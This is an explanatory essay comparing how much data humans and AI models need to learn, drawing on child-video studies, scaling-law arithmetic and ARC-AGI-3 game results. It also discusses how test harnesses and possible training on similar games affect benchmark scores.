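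Experiments with cameras on children's heads test the role of the senses more directly. In a 2024 New York University study reported by Scientific American, Vong, Lake and their colleagues trained a model on 61 hours of video and speech from one child, and it learned to connect some words with the objects they name. DonanımHaber's *En gelişmiş yapay zeka bile henüz bir bebek kadar zeki değil*, a Turkish news report, describes a larger project, the EgoBabyVLM Challenge, which researchers from Meta, Stanford and elsewhere built around some 1,000 hours of such video. Advanced models did worse than expected on these messy recordings, so more senses don't by themselves make today's methods as efficient as a baby.

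A model trained on recordings of what a child sees also can't act on its surroundings. In Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language*, Gert Westermann argues that children learn easily because they take an active part in a social and physical world. A toddler can drop a cup to see what happens or ask what it is called, while the model can learn only from what other people chose to do and ask.

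### Does evolution count as pretraining?

Evolution shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years. Some researchers conclude that this did for people what pretraining on trillions of tokens does for a model, so a fair comparison would count only the data a model sees after pretraining. Frank lists evolved knowledge as one possible explanation of the gap. This knowledge could be inborn ideas about objects and agents, or brain structures that make such ideas easy to learn.

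The usual objection is that the genome can store too little information. *The sample efficiency black hole* gives the genome's size as 3 gigabytes, while the parameters of a leading model take up terabytes. The objection is even stronger because the genome's 3 billion letters come in only four kinds, so each takes two bits and the whole genome fits into about 0.75 gigabytes. The brain has around 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Storing one bit for each would take 12,500 gigabytes, almost 17,000 times the genome's capacity.

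Evolution therefore can't have passed down the equivalent of a trained model's parameters. But a small amount of information can greatly reduce the data a learner needs. "Things still exist when you can't see them" fits on one line, while a system might need thousands of hours of video to discover it. The essay suggests that evolution found good settings for learning and good goals for the learner to pursue, which would take little space. So the size of the genome rules out inherited facts about chemistry, but evolution could still explain why people learn so quickly.

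How much evolution adds to the first count depends on what we include. At five characters a word, a person's 200 million words come to about 1 gigabyte, so adding the entire genome would less than double the total. Adding the experience of every ancestor would make the total immense, but then a model's total would also have to include the history of everyone who wrote its training text.

### Would a bigger model need less data?

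Larger models learn more from the same text, and the brain is larger than any model if each synapse counts as a parameter. *The sample efficiency black hole* puts leading models at about 5 trillion parameters, a twentieth of the number of synapses. However, it argues that size can't close the gap, and the argument can be checked with the formula that DeepMind published in 2022 for its Chinchilla models:

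L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's error in predicting text, N is its number of parameters and D is its number of training tokens. E is the error that no model could avoid, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to experiments, with α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. When developers split a fixed amount of computation between size and data to minimize error, the size term A/N^α is β/α, or 0.82, times the data term B/D^β, so the two terms add up to 1.82 times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so its data term could be 1.82 times as large at the same error. D could then shrink by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5.

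A saving of 8.5 times is far smaller than a gap of at least 25,000 times. The formula describes only one family of methods, at finite sizes, so it doesn't show what a different method could achieve. But it does suggest that people aren't just very large language models.

Another defence of the models is that their data cover far more than one person's knowledge. By the age of 30, a lawyer who has read two books a week for ten years has read about 100 million words. A model's 50 trillion tokens are about 500,000 times that. But suppose those tokens cover 5,000 fields equally. Each field then gets 10 billion tokens, about 100 times the lawyer's reading. This is the fairest way to compare the data needed for a broad profile, but the average understates how much data a single field would need on its own. A model trained only on its 10 billion tokens of law would do worse in law, because it would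 miss what it now learns about language and the world from the other 4,999 fields.

### Learning one new task

The second count compares how much additional data an educated adult and a trained model each need to learn something new. For the model, the amount depends on whether it has to retain the new skill.

A model can learn temporarily from its prompt without any change to its parameters, which is called *in-context learning*. Suppose a prompt gives three words in an invented code, "cat" as "dbu", "dog" as "eph" and "sun" as "tvo", and then asks for "pen". A capable model works out that each letter moves one place along the alphabet and answers "qfo". It needed three examples, about as many as a person would. Frank notes that this ability seems to appear only in models with very large training sets, so models seem to need a lot of training data before they can learn new tasks from a few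 examples.

To make a skill last, developers have to train it into the model's parameters, which takes much more data and labour. *The sample efficiency black hole* says that each skill requires at least hundreds of human experts to write example answers and marking schemes. In one common method of reinforcement learning, the model then attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might try a textbook problem once or twice. The essay uses this difference to answer the argument from evolution. If pretraining only made up for evolution, a pretrained model should be able to learn a new skill with as little data and practice as an educated adult, but it needs far more.

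### Games without instructions

The ARC puzzles from the previous section test in-context learning with a few examples each. They have become less informative because developers can generate millions of similar puzzles for training. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reports evidence of such training. Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' colour names correctly in its reasoning, although its prompt gave only numbers and never mentioned ARC.

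The foundation's newer test, ARC-AGI-3, has 135 small games, 110 of them private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can use a few keys or select a cell, but nobody explains the rules or the goal. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, and required each game to differ from existing ones. Each game has several levels, and later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones.

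The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level,

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

where a is the number of actions the AI took and h is a human baseline. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 per cent for the level, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. In a game with five, they have weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 out of 15, so a perfect player who gets stuck after the third level scores 6/15, or 40 per cent. To save money, the testers stop an AI once it has used five times as many actions as the median person. Thinking is free, since only moves that affect the game count.

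The human score of 100 per cent is based only on people who completed the level. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it if at least two of them finished every level. The baseline h is roughly the middle result among those who completed the level, such as the third best of five. The average tester would therefore score below 100 per cent on any game that some of the ten couldn't finish. Different people may also have solved different games, so 100 per cent is closer to the score of a composite human than to that of an ordinary one, though the composite is much less capable than a team of experts.

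The table shows verified results on a private set of 55 games. The last column is one divided by the square root of the score. This is how many actions the model would have taken for each human action if it had finished every level and been equally efficient on each.

| 2026 | Model | Score | Actions per human action |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | 14 |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 3.6 |
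| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 1.8 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% | 1.3 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, provider's harness | 99.9% | 1.0 |

Opus 4.6 can't have finished everything with 14 times as many actions, because the testers would have stopped it at five. It must have failed nearly every level. (At launch, the best score was 0.37 per cent, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the baseline was then the second-best person of the ten, which the foundation later relaxed.)

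Astra's results come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which also reports that the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and developed its own shorthand for planning moves. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reported the same scores on 28 October.

### Why the harness matters

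A harness is the software that shows a model the game, passes on its moves and determines what information it keeps between moves. With the standard harness, Astra kept only the notes it wrote. The other harness preserved its reasoning between moves and condensed older material when the record got too long. The scores differed by 37 points, largely because Astra had to repeat earlier reasoning when it used the standard harness.

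OpenAI had made the same complaint about its previous model in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The two settings do what the second harness does, and they raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games from about 13 to 38.3 per cent. The public games are easier, so this doesn't put it ahead of Opus 5's 30.2 per cent. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings that every customer can use, if testers report them along with the cost, but he rules out harnesses built for the benchmark.

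His distinction matters because a custom harness can do much of the learning in advance. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, report that Claude models scored 99 per cent on the public games without any change to their parameters. The harness makes the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens and use it to plan. The result is self-reported and covers only games that anyone can study. Such help can fail to carry over. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97 per cent on a version of one game but left it at 0 on another.

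The standard harness is better for comparing models with each other because it treats them alike. The provider's harness seems fairer for comparing a model with people, because the human players remembered what they had been thinking a move earlier and didn't have to rely on notes.

Researchers disagree about what still limits weaker systems. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that perception isn't the problem for leading models, since the right strategy lets them win without changing how they see the grid. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (November 2026) argues that scores depend on perception, not planning. Both may be right about different systems, since entrants in the official competition must run their programs offline on a single graphics chip within nine hours.

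### How far the result reaches

When its reasoning was preserved, Astra learned these games from as few moves as people did. Six months earlier, no model could get past the easiest levels. This evidence suggests that models are now very close to people by the second count, but it comes from one kind of task, and developers knew what kind it was.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and could have trained it on similar games. The article reports that Opus 5 improved on its predecessor much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. When a Witness game used common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move, but when a game combined rules in an unfamiliar way, it did worse than the older model. Ning thinks this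 is consistent with training on the genre, although his test can't show what Anthropic did. The same doubt applies to Astra, which came later still. If Astra had practised on thousands of similar games, its few moves in each new game would come at the end of a long course of training.

Counting only moves also favours a player that can think at length between them. The run that scored 99.9 per cent cost about $19,000, or $340 a game, while people finish most of the games in a few minutes. Astra matched people in sample efficiency, meaning how much it had to observe, but its reasoning about what it saw was more expensive.

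### Does the learning last?

Astra loses what it learns in one game when it starts the next, because its notes last only as long as the game. This hardly affects its score, since the designers made the games so different, but it would affect its performance in most jobs. GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage in 2025 reflected the same limitation. Preserving a model's reasoning within a session doesn't remove this limitation.

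Some systems do change their parameters after the main training. In *test-time training*, a program trains briefly on the examples in the puzzle it is about to solve. *ARC-AGI-3* credits the method with a breakthrough in the foundation's 2024 competition. The 2025 winners, a team from NVIDIA, used it with a small model to solve 24 per cent of the second generation of ARC puzzles. This shows that a few examples can usefully change a model's parameters. The competitions didn't test whether the model still had the skill later, or whether it had lost others.

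People and models are therefore close in data efficiency on a task that fits into one session, but the gap widens again when work builds up over months. Suppose an employee needs 50 examples to learn how a firm handles refunds, and a model needs only 5 but has to reread them every morning. On the first day the model is ten times as efficient. But Chollet's formula counts every rereading, so the two are level at 50 after ten working days, and after 250 the model has needed 1,250. The firm may not mind the rereading, which costs very little. It would mind more that the model lacks everything else the employee learned in those 250 days that nobody wrote down for it.
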